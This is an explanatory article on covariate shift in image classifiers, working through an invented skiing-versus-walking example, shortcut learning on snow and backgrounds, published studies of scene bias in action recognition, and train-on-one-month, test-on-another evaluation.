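# Covariate shift and seasonal bias in image classifiers

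## What covariate shift is

Covariate shift is a change in a model's inputs while the probability of each label, given the input, stays the same. "Covariate" is a statistical term for an input variable. The shift arises when people train a model on data from one place or period and use it in another. Image classifiers, which assign labels to photographs, are exposed to it every year as the seasons change. Leaves fall, the light changes, and snow covers the ground, so a classifier trained on autumn photographs receives pictures of a kind that was rare in its training data.

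The statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira introduced the term in 2000, in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*. He wrote about sample surveys and designed experiments, where the observed covariate follows a different distribution from the one in the whole population. Machine-learning researchers then adopted the term. Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008), in *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation*, credit Shimodaira with the definition and list robot control, spam filtering and brain-computer interfaces among the fields where such shifts can occur. "Internal covariate shift" is a different concept, from the 2015 paper that introduced batch normalisation (a technique for rescaling the signals inside a neural network). It refers to changes in the inputs to a network's inner layers during training, which happen because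 the earlier layers are changing.

### Inputs, labels and expected error

Write X for the input, here a photograph, and Y for its label. A joint probability distribution P(X, Y) describes how often each combination of photograph and label turns up. A classifier h is a function that returns a label h(x) for every photograph x, and a loss function ℓ puts a price on its mistakes. The simplest loss charges 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The expected loss,

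R(h) = E[ℓ(h(X), Y)],

has the name "risk". With the zero-one loss it is simply the expected error: the probability that the classifier mislabels a random photograph from the distribution.

Computing the risk exactly would require the whole distribution, which nobody has. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of an online textbook on deep learning, explains that training instead minimises the average loss over a finite set of labelled examples, in the hope that this average is close to the risk. This is reasonable as long as the examples come from the same distribution as the photographs that the classifier will later have to label. A change of season breaks that condition. The labelled training images then come from one distribution, called the source, while the images the classifier is used on come from another, called the target. The error that matters is the error on the target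 distribution, but all the labels come from the source.

Some assumption has to connect the source and target distributions. The textbook chapter illustrates this with a classifier for cats and dogs. Suppose the distribution of photographs stays the same but every label flips, so that all cats now count as dogs. Someone with labelled source images and unlabelled target images cannot distinguish this from no change at all. Methods for dealing with shift therefore assume that some part of the joint distribution stays fixed, and the kinds of shift differ in which part that is.

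### Covariate, label and concept shift

Elementary probability allows two ways of splitting the joint distribution into factors:

P(X, Y) = P(Y|X) P(X) = P(X|Y) P(Y).

Amos Storkey uses these factorisations to catalogue types of shift in the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues.

Under covariate shift, P(X) differs between source and target while P(Y|X) is the same. P(Y|X) is the labelling rule, the probability of each label given the whole input. For example, when it snows in a town, photographs of people walking through snow become common, but any given kind of photograph is as likely to show skiing as it was in October. Storkey's example is the risk of lung cancer given a person's smoking habits. A public smoking ban changes how many people have each habit, but the risk for a given habit doesn't change.

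In label shift, which Storkey calls prior probability shift, P(Y) changes while P(X|Y), rather than P(Y|X), stays the same. For example, at a resort where snow lies from December to March, the February school holidays bring more skiers. The share of skiing photographs rises, but photographs of skiing and of walking each look as they did in January.

Concept shift is a difference in P(Y|X). Suppose a ski school trains on roller skis in summer, and the people who label its photographs mark a person on roller skis on a dry road as "skiing" if the photograph is from June and "walking" if it is from December. The same picture then has a different label in each season, so labels from the old season are wrong for the new one. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (Tasche, 2022) follows an older taxonomy that calls a change in P(Y|X) concept shift only when the input distribution stays the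 same. The wider sense, without that condition, is more useful for seasonal photographs because their contents will change anyway.

The textbook chapter suggests choosing between the assumptions by thinking about causes. Covariate shift is natural where the input causes the label, as smoking causes cancer, and label shift is natural where the label causes the input, as a disease causes its symptoms. This advice doesn't fit photographs well. A person's skiing partly determines how the picture looks, which points to label shift. But the weather also affects the picture, and when snow falls on the footpaths, photographs of walkers look different, so P(X|Y) is no longer constant.

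### A constructed example: skiing or walking

An invented example, with invented numbers, illustrates the definitions. A classifier labels photographs "skiing" or "walking". The input X records only whether the ground is snowy or bare and whether skis are visible. The source distribution consists of photographs taken in autumn, at a place where people ski on the first snow higher up and walk in the still-green valley. The target distribution consists of photographs taken there in midwinter, when the valley is also white.

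| Kind of photograph | Share in autumn (source) | Share in midwinter (target) | Probability of skiing, both seasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow, skis visible | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| Snow, no skis visible | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Bare ground, skis visible | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| Bare ground, no skis visible | 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

The labelling rule allows exceptions, such as people carrying their skis across a car park or skiers standing in powder so deep that it hides their skis.

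This is covariate shift because P(X), shown in the two columns of shares, differs between the seasons, while P(Y|X), shown in the last column, is the same in both. Nearly all of the change in P(X) comes from photographs without skis, which have shifted from bare ground to snow.

The proportion of skiing photographs hardly moves. Skis are visible in 43% of the autumn photographs and 42% of the midwinter ones, so

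P(skiing) in autumn = 0.95 × 0.43 + 0.05 × 0.57 = 0.437,

P(skiing) in midwinter = 0.95 × 0.42 + 0.05 × 0.58 = 0.428.

In the other factorisation, P(X|Y)P(Y), the balance of the labels P(Y) is nearly constant between autumn and midwinter, but P(X|Y) changes greatly. Among photographs of walkers, those with snow and no skis make up about 3% in autumn and 83% in midwinter. Label shift assumes that P(X|Y) stays fixed, so the assumption fails badly here.

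### The whole image and the snow cue

Now suppose that a classifier ignores the skis and bases its answer on the ground alone. In autumn this is a tempting cue. Snowy photographs make up 0.42 of the total, and those that are snowy and show skiing make up 0.95 × 0.40 + 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.381. Hence

P(skiing | snow) in autumn = 0.381 / 0.42 = 0.91.

In midwinter snowy photographs make up 0.90 of the total, and the snowy skiing ones 0.95 × 0.40 + 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.405:

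P(skiing | snow) in midwinter = 0.405 / 0.90 = 0.45.

The probability of skiing given the whole photograph has not changed, but the probability given only that the photograph contains snow has halved. Given only bare ground, it has risen from 0.10 to 0.23. The covariate-shift assumption therefore holds for the whole image but not for the snow cue alone, so for a classifier that uses only snow, the arrival of winter amounts to concept shift.

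P(skiing | snow) averages the labelling rule over all snowy photographs, weighting each kind by how common it is. In both seasons, the rule gives a probability of skiing of 0.95 for snowy photographs with skis in them and 0.05 for those without. The average falls between autumn and midwinter because the share of snowy photographs with skis drops from about 95% to 44%.

The same thing can happen with any representation, meaning the features that a model computes from an image and bases its prediction on. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, point out that covariate shift may hold for X but fail for a representation of X. They add that it carries over in general only if the representation is invertible, meaning that the input can be reconstructed from it. Tasche shows that invertibility is a stronger condition than necessary.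 He proves that a representation inherits the covariate-shift property for every target distribution that overlaps with the source (a condition explained below) if and only if it is statistically sufficient under the source distribution. A representation is sufficient if, once it is known, the rest of the image does not change the probability of the label.

In the example, the skis pass the test because, when they are visible, the probability of skiing is 0.95 on both snow and bare ground. The snow fails because, when it is present, the probability is still either 0.95 or 0.05, depending on whether skis are visible.

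These numbers illustrate one half of Tasche's proof. For every insufficient cue, meaning one that leaves out relevant information, we can select part of the source distribution as a target in which the probability of the label given the cue is different. If we keep only the snowy photographs without skis, for example, P(skiing | snow) falls from 0.91 to 0.05. The labelling rule for whole images stays the same because we have only removed photographs.

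Not every winter would break the snow cue, however. If the extra snowy photographs had contained skis in the autumn proportion of twenty to one, and the mixture on bare ground had also kept its proportions, P(skiing | snow) would still be 0.91. Tasche allows that an insufficient cue may keep the property for particular targets, so whether a user can rely on the cue depends on the target.

The distinction matters even for estimating the proportion of each label. Under covariate shift, averaging the labelling rule over the new inputs gives the new proportions, which is how the 0.428 above was calculated. Doing the same with snow alone means weighting the autumn probabilities by the midwinter shares of snowy and bare ground, which gives 0.91 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.10 ≈ 0.83, nearly double the true figure. Under label shift, a similarly simple method does work, because it relies on P(cue | label),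 which stays the same. Tasche shows that its counterpart for covariate shift fails in general, because P(label | cue) may change, as it does here. A claim that covariate shift holds is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which X it refers to.

### Overlap

A classifier can learn about midwinter from the autumn labels only if the autumn data contain at least a few photographs of each kind that will appear in midwinter. This condition, called overlap, requires every kind of input found in the target to have positive probability in the source. Sugiyama and colleagues assume overlap by requiring the source density to be above zero everywhere in the input domain. Johansson and colleagues use a graded version, in which the source density must be at least some ε > 0 wherever the target has any mass. A larger ε guarantees denser source coverage of the target's inputs.

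The skiing example satisfies overlap, but only barely for photographs of snow without skis, which make up 2% of autumn photographs and half of midwinter ones. The ratio of target to source probability, here 25, is called the importance weight and is the basis of a standard correction. A training set of 1,000 autumn photographs would contain about 20 of snow without skis, and on average only one of those would show skiing.

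If that 0.02 were zero, the case could still meet the definition of covariate shift. The definition requires one labelling rule that is consistent with both distributions, and any rule is consistent with the source for inputs that the source doesn't contain. Tasche notes that the source and target may even have no inputs in common under covariate shift. Nobody can learn the rule for the missing inputs from the source, even though it exists.

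Johansson and colleagues give an example with a square divided into quadrants. Source points lie in the upper left and lower right, and target points lie in the upper right and lower left. The correct label is 1 in the upper half and 0 in the lower half. The rules "upper half means 1" and "left half means 1" both classify every source point correctly, but on the target the first is still always right and the second is always wrong. The source labels cannot distinguish the two rules, and unlabelled target points don't help because each coordinate taken alone has the same distribution in both domains. Choosing between the rules requires outside knowledge about which coordinate matters.

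The snow cue suggests adding information to X until the labelling rule is stable, but this can also reduce overlap. The textbook chapter describes a recommender system that works well through the winter but keeps recommending Santa hats long after Christmas. If the input is the customer's profile, the probability that a given customer buys a hat has dropped sharply by January, which is concept shift. If the input also includes the date, the rule can stay constant, with customers buying Santa hats in December and not in January. But a December training set contains no January dates, so there is no overlap. Johansson and colleagues observe that overlap becomes less likely as the number of input dimensions grows, and photographs have very many. Dropping information can restore overlap, but it may remove what kept the labelling rule the same.

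### When the image fixes the label

With real photographs the assumption often looks safer than in the example, because a careful viewer can usually tell from the full picture what is going on. If this were always possible, P(skiing | X) would be 1 for some photographs and 0 for all the others, and these values would be the same in every season, as long as the word "skiing" kept its meaning. Tasche states the general result that if the input determines the label, every target distribution is related to the source by covariate shift. *Environment and Distribution Shift* adds that this is true even where the label causes the input, so in this case we don't need to settle what causes what in a photograph.

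The example uses 0.95 and 0.05 because it reduces a photograph to two facts. "Skis visible" is itself only a cue compared with the full picture. If many more people carried skis across the car park in midwinter, the 0.95 would fall, although each complete photograph would still have the same correct label. The example assumes this doesn't happen, but in practice somebody would have to check.

A covariate shift assumption that holds for every possible target gives no information about the actual one. It does not limit how far the inputs may move, and it does not show whether a classifier has learned the labelling rule or only something that correlated with it in the training set. Shai Ben-David, in his chapter of the volume by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, calls covariate shift "far from being sufficient" for success on a new distribution. His example uses numbers between 0 and 1 whose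 label depends on the hundredth decimal digit. All source points have label 1 and all target points have label 0. A classifier that always predicts 1 is right on every source point and wrong on every target point, even though the same labelling rule applies to both. A classifier that works by setting a threshold on the number line cannot distinguish the two sets of points.

However, Ben-David also proves that under covariate shift the error can rise by no more than the largest difference between the probability of any set of inputs in the source and its probability in the target. In the skiing example that difference is 0.48, for the photographs with snow and no skis. A classifier with an error of 5% in autumn is therefore guaranteed an error of at most 53% in midwinter, which is worse than the 50% expected from tossing a coin. The guarantee is also hard to use for rich inputs such as photographs,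 because a finite sample generally does not give a reliable estimate of the difference.

Ben-David's example and the quadrants both lack overlap. Overlap makes the correct rule learnable in principle, given enough labelled source images and a model able to express the rule, but it does not ensure that a particular model will use the right features. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) constructs a case with several input features, all uniform between 0 and 1 in the source. The label depends only on the first feature. In the target, high values of that feature become somewhat more common, but no input becomes impossible, so covariate shift and overlap both hold. The model's representation keeps only the second feature, which has the same distribution in source and target, so comparing the two in that representation reveals no shift. However, the proportion of positive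 labels has risen, and the retained feature carries no information about which inputs are positive.

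## Why a classifier fails when the labelling rule stays the same

Covariate shift does not change which classifier is best. The classifier that makes the fewest mistakes gives each photograph its more probable label, and the labelling rule fixes those probabilities regardless of how often each kind of photograph turns up. In the skiing example, the best classifier answers "skiing" whenever skis are visible, and its error is 5% in both autumn and midwinter. A change in the best classifier therefore cannot explain why a classifier trained in autumn does worse in winter.

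The same argument covers models that output probabilities instead of labels. In the course slides *Lecture 3*, Tian (2024) derives it for the log loss, −log p(y|x), which is larger the less probability a model gave to the correct label. At any input x, a model's expected loss exceeds that of the true labelling rule by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, a measure of difference between distributions that is never negative. The average of this excess over inputs is therefore never negative either, whatever the inputs' frequencies, so the true rule has the lowest risk on both the source and the target.

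This shows that one rule is best everywhere, but training may not find it. The model class may be too simple to contain it. The source may have few or no examples of what is common in the target. Even with a capable model and good coverage, the model may learn a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the source but not reliably in the target. Several of these causes can affect one classifier at once.

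### A model class that is too simple

Suppose that y = x² exactly, and that someone fits a straight line to inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1. Least squares gives y = x − 1/6, with a mean squared error of 1/180, or 0.0056. Between 1 and 2 the error of the same line is

∫₁² (x² − x + 1/6)² dx ≈ 1.34,

about 240 times as large. At x = 2 the line gives 1.83 where the correct value is 4. The relation between x and y is the same on both intervals, but a straight line can only approximate it, and the best approximation depends on where the inputs lie. Between 1 and 2 the best line is y = 3x − 13/6, and its error there is again 0.0056. A quadratic fitted to exact points between 0 and 1 would recover x² and make no error on either interval.

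The two intervals share only an endpoint, so this example also lacks overlap, but a line can fail even with full overlap. Suppose 90% of the source inputs lie between 0 and 1 and 10% between 1 and 2, and these shares are reversed in the target. The best line for the source has an error of 0.063 on the source and 0.26 on the target, while the best line for the target has an error of 0.063 on the target.

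A model is correctly specified if some setting of its parameters reproduces the true labelling rule, and misspecified if none does. Shimodaira's 2000 paper showed that whether covariate shift calls for a correction depends on this distinction. Maximum likelihood chooses the parameters that make the observed labels most probable. If the model is correctly specified, the unweighted version is enough, and for large samples no weighted version is more precise. If the model is misspecified, the unweighted fit approaches the best approximation for the source, which may not be the best for the target. Weighting the source examples to resemble the target can correct this.

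Shimodaira left open what happens with a limited sample, and whether some method other than weighting could do better. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, answer both questions for a broad class of correctly specified models with a fixed number of parameters. They prove that, once the sample is large enough, the excess risk of unweighted maximum likelihood on the target is at most of the order of

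Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) / n,

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. Here n is the number of source examples, and I_S and I_T are the Fisher information matrices, which measure how precisely source and target inputs would pin down the parameters. They also prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The result needs no upper limit on the importance weights. In their linear regression example the source inputs have mean zero and variance 1 in each of d dimensions, and the target inputs have mean α and variance σ². The trace is then ‖α‖² + σ²d, so moving the target further away makes the predictions less precise, but more source data still brings them to the right answer. For misspecified models, Ge and colleagues show that there are cases in which unweighted maximum likelihood never reaches the best fit for the target, however large the sample, while the weighted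 version does.

It is unclear how far these theorems apply to image classifiers. Ge and colleagues argue that large models are expressive enough to be approximately well specified. But they assume a training loss with a single minimum and an invertible information matrix, and deep networks generally have neither. Misspecification is still a practical concern for simpler models. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) notes that a least-squares fit to the source data may not minimise error on the target data, and it adjusts the strength of the weighting because large weights make the estimates unstable. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) found that the effect of weights in standard deep networks mostly disappeared as training continued.

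### Few source examples where the target is dense

Even a correctly specified model has to estimate its parameters from the examples it gets. With only the 20 or so photographs of snow without skis in an autumn set of 1,000, its estimate of the probability of skiing for this kind has a standard error of

√(0.05 × 0.95 / 20) ≈ 0.049,

about as large as the probability itself. A set of 1,000 midwinter photographs would contain about 500 of them and give a standard error of 0.010. The imprecision matters little in autumn, when it affects 2% of photographs, but in midwinter it affects half.

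The formula from Ge and colleagues puts a figure on the total cost. For a model with a separate parameter for each of the four kinds of photograph, the trace is the sum of the importance weights:

0.40/0.40 + 0.50/0.02 + 0.02/0.03 + 0.08/0.55 ≈ 26.8.

Without a shift, every ratio would be 1 and the sum would be 4. The model therefore needs about 6.7 times as many autumn photographs as midwinter photographs to be equally precise about midwinter. Nearly all the increase comes from the photographs of snow without skis.

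With only four kinds of photograph this is a mild problem, because 20 examples are almost always enough to show that "walking" is the more common label. Real photographs vary much more. Those with snow but no skis can include fog, dusk, sledges and children in snowsuits, and 20 examples won't cover them all. *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models* (2024) studies a high-dimensional version of the problem, using ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large coefficients) with more parameters than examples. The source inputs vary mostly along a few directions. If the target inputs vary little along the other directions, the model can do about as well as it would without a shift. If they vary a lot along those directions, the excess error in some cases shrinks only as 1/√n, where n is the number of examples, so halving it takes four times as many.

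### No overlap

Now change the example so that the autumn data contain no snowy photographs without skis, and the missing 2% show bare ground without skis instead. Compare the rule "skiing if skis" with the rule "skiing if skis or snow". They give the same answer for every autumn photograph, and both are right 95% of the time. In midwinter the first is still right 95% of the time, while the second scores

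0.95 × 0.40 + 0.05 × 0.50 + 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.95 × 0.08 = 0.50.

As in the quadrants example, more source data would not help to choose between the two. Which one a classifier learns depends on the model class and the training procedure.

A restrictive model class can help when the source and target data don't overlap. The quadratic fitted between 0 and 1 is also correct between 1 and 2 because its three coefficients determine the whole curve. If the class also contained curves that follow x² up to 1 and then bend away, many of them would fit the source perfectly and fail on the target. A more flexible model therefore remedies misspecification, but it can make a lack of overlap more harmful.

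### The snow rule and the skis rule

The original example satisfies overlap, but a model that can see both the ground and the skis may still learn to look at the snow. The rule "skiing if snow" is right 95% of the time when snow and skis appear together or are both absent, and 5% of the time when only one of them is present. Taking the four kinds of photograph in the order of the earlier table, its accuracy is

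autumn: 0.95 × 0.40 + 0.05 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.03 + 0.95 × 0.55 = 0.905,

midwinter: 0.95 × 0.40 + 0.05 × 0.50 + 0.05 × 0.02 + 0.95 × 0.08 = 0.482.

The rule "skiing if skis" is right 95% of the time for every kind, so the shares make no difference:

autumn: 0.95 × (0.40 + 0.02 + 0.03 + 0.55) = 0.95,

midwinter: 0.95 × (0.40 + 0.50 + 0.02 + 0.08) = 0.95.

The snow rule's accuracy drops by 42.3 points, close to the maximum of 48 under Ben-David's bound. In midwinter it is less accurate than labelling every image "walking", which would be right 57.2% of the time.

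In autumn the two rules give different labels for only 5% of photographs, those with snow but no skis or skis but no snow. The skis rule is right on 95% of these and the snow rule on 5%, so their overall accuracy differs by 0.05 × 0.90, or 4.5 percentage points. In midwinter they give different labels for 52% of photographs, and the difference in accuracy is 46.8 points.

### Why training may settle on the snow rule

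A gap of 4.5 points is easy to miss in a small training set. In 20 random autumn photographs, the two rules have a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of agreeing on every one. But in 1,000 photographs they would disagree on about 50, and the skis rule would be right on about 47 of those. For training sets of that size, chance can't be the explanation.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) treats many failures of deep learning as symptoms of one problem, shortcut learning. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) separates two properties of a feature that affect whether a model comes to rely on it, predictivity and availability. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) restates the definition of predictivity as the fraction of examples in which the feature's sign matches the label. In the autumn photographs, it is 0.905 for snow and 0.95 for skis. Availability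 is how easily a model can extract and use the feature, which *Sometimes less is more* notes is much harder to define mathematically. Snow is plausibly more available than skis, since it covers much of the picture in one colour, while skis are thin and often partly hidden. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* found that changing the extent, colour and spatial frequency (fineness of detail) of image backgrounds altered how readily models learned shortcuts, and that availability could outweigh predictivity.

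A small calculation shows how that can happen. Suppose that a model computes

score = a × c × snow + b × skis

and answers "skiing" if the score is positive. Each cue is +1 when present and −1 when absent, c is the strength of the snow signal relative to the ski signal, and training adjusts the weights a and b, starting from zero. In the first step of gradient descent on the log loss, each weight changes in proportion to the strength of its signal, multiplied by the fraction of photographs on which the cue is right minus the fraction on which it is wrong. That difference is 0.81 for snow and 0.90 for skis. The strength c counts twice, once in the change to a and again when the model multiplies a by c. After one step, snow and skis therefore contribute to the score in the ratio 0.81c² to 0.90. Snow dominates as soon as c exceeds 1.054. A snow signal only slightly more than 5% stronger makes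 the early classifier identical to the snow rule for all four kinds of photograph.

In this simple model, the weight on snow returns to zero with enough autumn photographs and continued training. But a large network can fit the conflicting 5% of photographs by memorising each one, which leaves little training loss to move the network from snow to skis. Experiments also show a difference between simple and deep models. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) summarises the work on availability as finding a stronger shortcut bias in non-linear models, particularly deep ones, and no bias in linear models.

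*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) finds that models trained in the usual way, by gradient descent on the log loss, rely on shortcuts even when a stable feature completely determines the label. The shortcuts are often less predictive than the stable feature, and the best predictor for the training data is also the best for the test data. The paper attributes this reliance to margin maximisation, the tendency of such training to push the decision boundary as far as possible from the training examples. Predictivity and availability are also hard to separate in practice. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) varied the correlation between a shortcut and the true label and found that the shortcut's measured availability rose with that correlation.

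Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, describe the choice of feature as a trade-off between the bits needed to describe a rule and the bits needed to describe the labels once the rule is known. In the skiing example, recording an autumn label takes on average 0.453 bits if we know whether there is snow and 0.286 bits if we know whether there are skis, a difference of 0.167 bits per photograph. If a ski detector took 1,000 bits more to describe than a snow detector (an invented figure), using skis would give a shorter total description only after about 6,000 photographs. On this account, more data can rule out a trivial shortcut. Marty and colleagues also identify the opposite case, in which the unreliable cue is the complex one and limiting the data keeps the model from learning it. On a partly synthetic benchmark, the features their networks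 used changed with the amount of data as the theory predicts.

The preference for simple features also depends on the design of the network. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) used collages of a handwritten digit and a small photograph, designed so that either half predicted the label. A network with the standard ReLU activation function tended to rely on the simpler half as a shortcut. The researchers could steer the network towards either half by using activation functions learned for that purpose.

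### Wolves, huskies and snow

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin deliberately created the best-known example of a snow shortcut in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). They hand-picked 20 training photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, then trained a logistic regression on features from an early layer of a pre-trained network. On 60 further images, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like. A rule based on snow fit the training labels as well as one based on the animal, so the classifier could not learn from them which rule was correct.

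The researchers deliberately built a bad classifier to see whether people would notice. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students, all with some training in machine learning. Eight predictions were correct, and the two errors were a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. Ten of the students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue. After they saw which parts of each image drove the prediction, three trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow. The study shows that a classifier can rely on snow and that a user can overlook this, but not how often the problem arises in data that has not been deliberately arranged.

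### Scenery in action recognition

Research on recognising actions in video comes closer to the skiing example, and much of it uses data that people collected for other purposes. Li, Li and Vasconcelos (2018), in *RESOUND*, asked how well scenery alone identifies the action in standard datasets. They took a network trained to recognise 365 types of scene, left it unchanged, and trained only a linear classifier to predict the action from its features. They define the bias of a dataset D towards a representation φ as

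B(D, φ) = log [M(D, φ) / M_rnd],

where M(D, φ) is the accuracy that the representation makes possible and M_rnd is the accuracy of guessing. The logarithm is the natural one, so the published values convert back into accuracies.

| Dataset | Number of actions | Scene bias | Accuracy from scene features | Accuracy of guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCF101 | 101 | 4.09 | 60% | 1.0% |
| Kinetics | 400 | 3.96 | 13% | 0.25% |
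| HMDB51 | 51 | 2.92 | 37% | 2.0% |
| Diving48 | 48 | 1.26 | 7% | 2.1% |

Li and colleagues built Diving48 to have little bias of this kind, since competitive dives all take place above similar pools. The measure of bias tends to be higher for datasets with many classes, because random guessing is less accurate on them. This is why Kinetics comes close to UCF101 although the scene features identify far fewer of its actions. The frames also still contained the people, so the "scene" features may have carried information about them. A high value shows that the dataset contains a shortcut, but a network trained on the data may not use it.

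In *Why Can't I Dance in the Mall?* (2019), Choi, Gao and colleagues trained a network on about 80,000 Kinetics clips using only the action labels, then tested whether a second classifier could identify the type of scene from the network's features. It was correct in 29.7% of cases, against 0.3% for guessing. Kinetics has no scene labels, so they used the answers of a separate scene network instead. The result shows that the network had encoded the scenery, but not that its predictions depended on it. There is better evidence for that in a second version, which they trained to discard scene information and whose features were more useful on other datasets. After further training on each dataset, the second version reached 20.5% accuracy on Diving48, against 18.0% for the first, and 84.5% on UCF101, against 83.5%. Across seven test splits, the relative gain tended to be larger where scenery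 was less predictive of the action, with a correlation of −0.90.

Videos with misleading settings provide a more direct test. Weinzaepfel and Rogez (2019) showed examples that the leading networks of the time got wrong, including a clip from a soccer field that they classified as shooting a goal regardless of what the person was doing.

### Tests on recent models

In *Seeing Beyond the Scene*, Zhou, Chung and Russakovsky (2025) tested five models on videos in which researchers had placed a person performing one action against the background of another, such as eating ice cream on a basketball court. The correct label is the person's action. They counted how often each model chose that label and how often it chose the action that matched the background. The models were Slow-Only, a conventional video classifier; CLIP and SigLIP2, which learn to match images with text; and two sizes of InternVL3,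 which answers questions about video. Each model chose from five options, so random guessing would pick each of these two actions 20% of the time.

| Model | Chose the person's action | Chose the background's action |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-Only | 35.8% | 55.4% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 29.3% | 53.7% |
| SigLIP2 | 25.5% | 58.9% |
| InternVL3, 8 billion parameters | 40.3% | 48.8% |
| InternVL3, 78 billion parameters | 45.7% | 48.4% |

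Every model chose the action associated with the background more often than the person's action, though the newer video models did so by a smaller margin. Within the InternVL3 family, models with more parameters recognised the person's action better, but the background errors persisted. Showing the model more frames improved recognition and reduced the background errors, presumably because movement helps to identify the action. The effect also varied with the background. When CLIP had to choose among all 400 Kinetics actions, it answered "ice skating" for 69% of the videos with an ice-skating background and never gave the person's action. It never answered with clarinet playing when the background came from a clarinet video, which could be filmed almost anywhere.

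Pasting a person into another video can leave visible traces that may make the person harder to recognise. This could make models choose the person's action less often even if they ignored the scenery, but it would not explain why they chose the background's action so much more often than chance. *MASH-VLM* (2025) avoided the problem by collecting 719 YouTube videos of real actions in unusual places, along with 601 that show only scenery. *Identifying Ethical Biases in Action Recognition Models* (2026) rendered computer-generated figures performing each action in an autumn park, a grey city square and a bright stadium. Across five models, accuracy for jogging and cartwheels was about the same in all three settings, but accuracy for golf and celebrating depended heavily on the background.

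Zhou and colleagues also found that the background is useful in ordinary videos. When they gave Slow-Only only the cut-out person, its accuracy on a 50-action version of Kinetics dropped from 49.9% to 23.5%. A model that ignores the background can therefore score lower on test data from the same distribution as its training data.

The Waterbirds dataset places birds on land or water backgrounds, with some deliberately mismatched. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that CLIP recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water and 70.1% on land, compared with 99.1% of landbirds on land and 90.5% on water. CLIP had learned from 400 million images with text, not from Waterbirds, so nobody had built this preference for matching backgrounds into its training. *From What to How* (2025) found CLIP more robust to misleading correlations than linear classifiers, and larger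 versions of CLIP more robust than smaller ones.

Results on unaltered photographs are harder to interpret. The CounterAnimals dataset contrasts animals in common and uncommon surroundings, and *SwordBench* (2026) lists 125 of its photographs of polar bears on snow and 109 on green backgrounds such as grass. CLIP models do worse on the uncommon set. But *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) found that a gap remained after the background was replaced with grey and the image cropped to the animal, so the background cannot be the whole explanation. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) objects that the dataset's makers used CLIP's own accuracy to divide the photographs, and reports that most of the failures are confusions between similar categories. A polar bear on grass may also be further from the camera or in an unusual pose, and the drop in accuracy alone does not show how much of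 it is due to the grass.

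## Measuring the loss between seasons and finding its cause

Tests with mismatched backgrounds can show that a classifier relies on scenery, but they can't show how much accuracy it will lose in a particular winter. Anyone with labelled images from several seasons can measure that loss by training on some months and testing on others.

### Why a random split hides the problem

The usual test is to shuffle all the labelled images, train on most of them and test on the rest. The training and test images then come from the same distribution, so the test cannot detect a loss caused by a change of distribution. If all the labelled photographs in the skiing example are from autumn, the snow rule scores about 90.5% on a random test set, but it will score only 48.2% in midwinter.

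Adding midwinter photographs to the pool doesn't fix this. In an equal mixture of the two seasons, the snow rule is right 69% of the time and the skis rule 95%. A classifier trained on that mixture is far more likely to learn to look for skis, and would then score 95% on the random test set. That figure is right for a classifier trained on both seasons, but it doesn't show how one trained only in autumn will do in its first winter.

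Shuffling also spreads near-duplicates across the training and test sets. If a camera takes ten pictures of one skier within a minute, some will land in each set. A network can then classify the test pictures correctly by recognising the skier's jacket or the light on that day.

Chen, Kyathanahally and colleagues (2024), in *Producing Plankton Classifiers that are Robust to Dataset Shift*, measured how much accuracy fell on images from new days, using an underwater camera in the Swiss lake Greifensee. They trained a small network on images in 35 classes, most of them types of plankton, and it labelled 92% of a random test set correctly. They then labelled up to 1,000 images from each of ten other days, and the network's accuracy on these was 77%. The camera, site and depth were the same throughout. The ten days fell in a gap between the training dates, so ageing equipment is unlikely to explain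 the drop. An ensemble of larger networks reached 83% on the ten days, though the researchers had used those same days to choose it.

### Training on one month and testing on another

A seasonal test holds out whole months, using none of their images to train the classifier or choose its settings. The training and test images must come from the same sites. If October's photographs come from a valley and January's from a ski resort, the test measures the effect of changing place as well as season. Fixed cameras, such as the camera traps biologists use to photograph wildlife, make it easy to keep the sites the same.

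With enough months, the results form a matrix in which A(i, j) is the accuracy of a classifier trained on images from month i and tested on images from month j. The diagonal entries A(j, j) use the same month for training and testing, but the two sets of images must still come from different days, and preferably different years. Each month should also supply the same number of training images. Otherwise, a month may seem better for training only because it has more data.

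In the skiing example, suppose the classifier trained in midwinter learns the skis rule. This is plausible because a rule based on snow would be right less than half the time.

| | Tested on autumn | Tested on midwinter |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on autumn (snow rule) | 90.5% | 48.2% |
| Trained on midwinter (skis rule) | 95% | 95% |

The loss depends on the direction. Going from autumn to midwinter is a disaster, while going from midwinter to autumn costs nothing.

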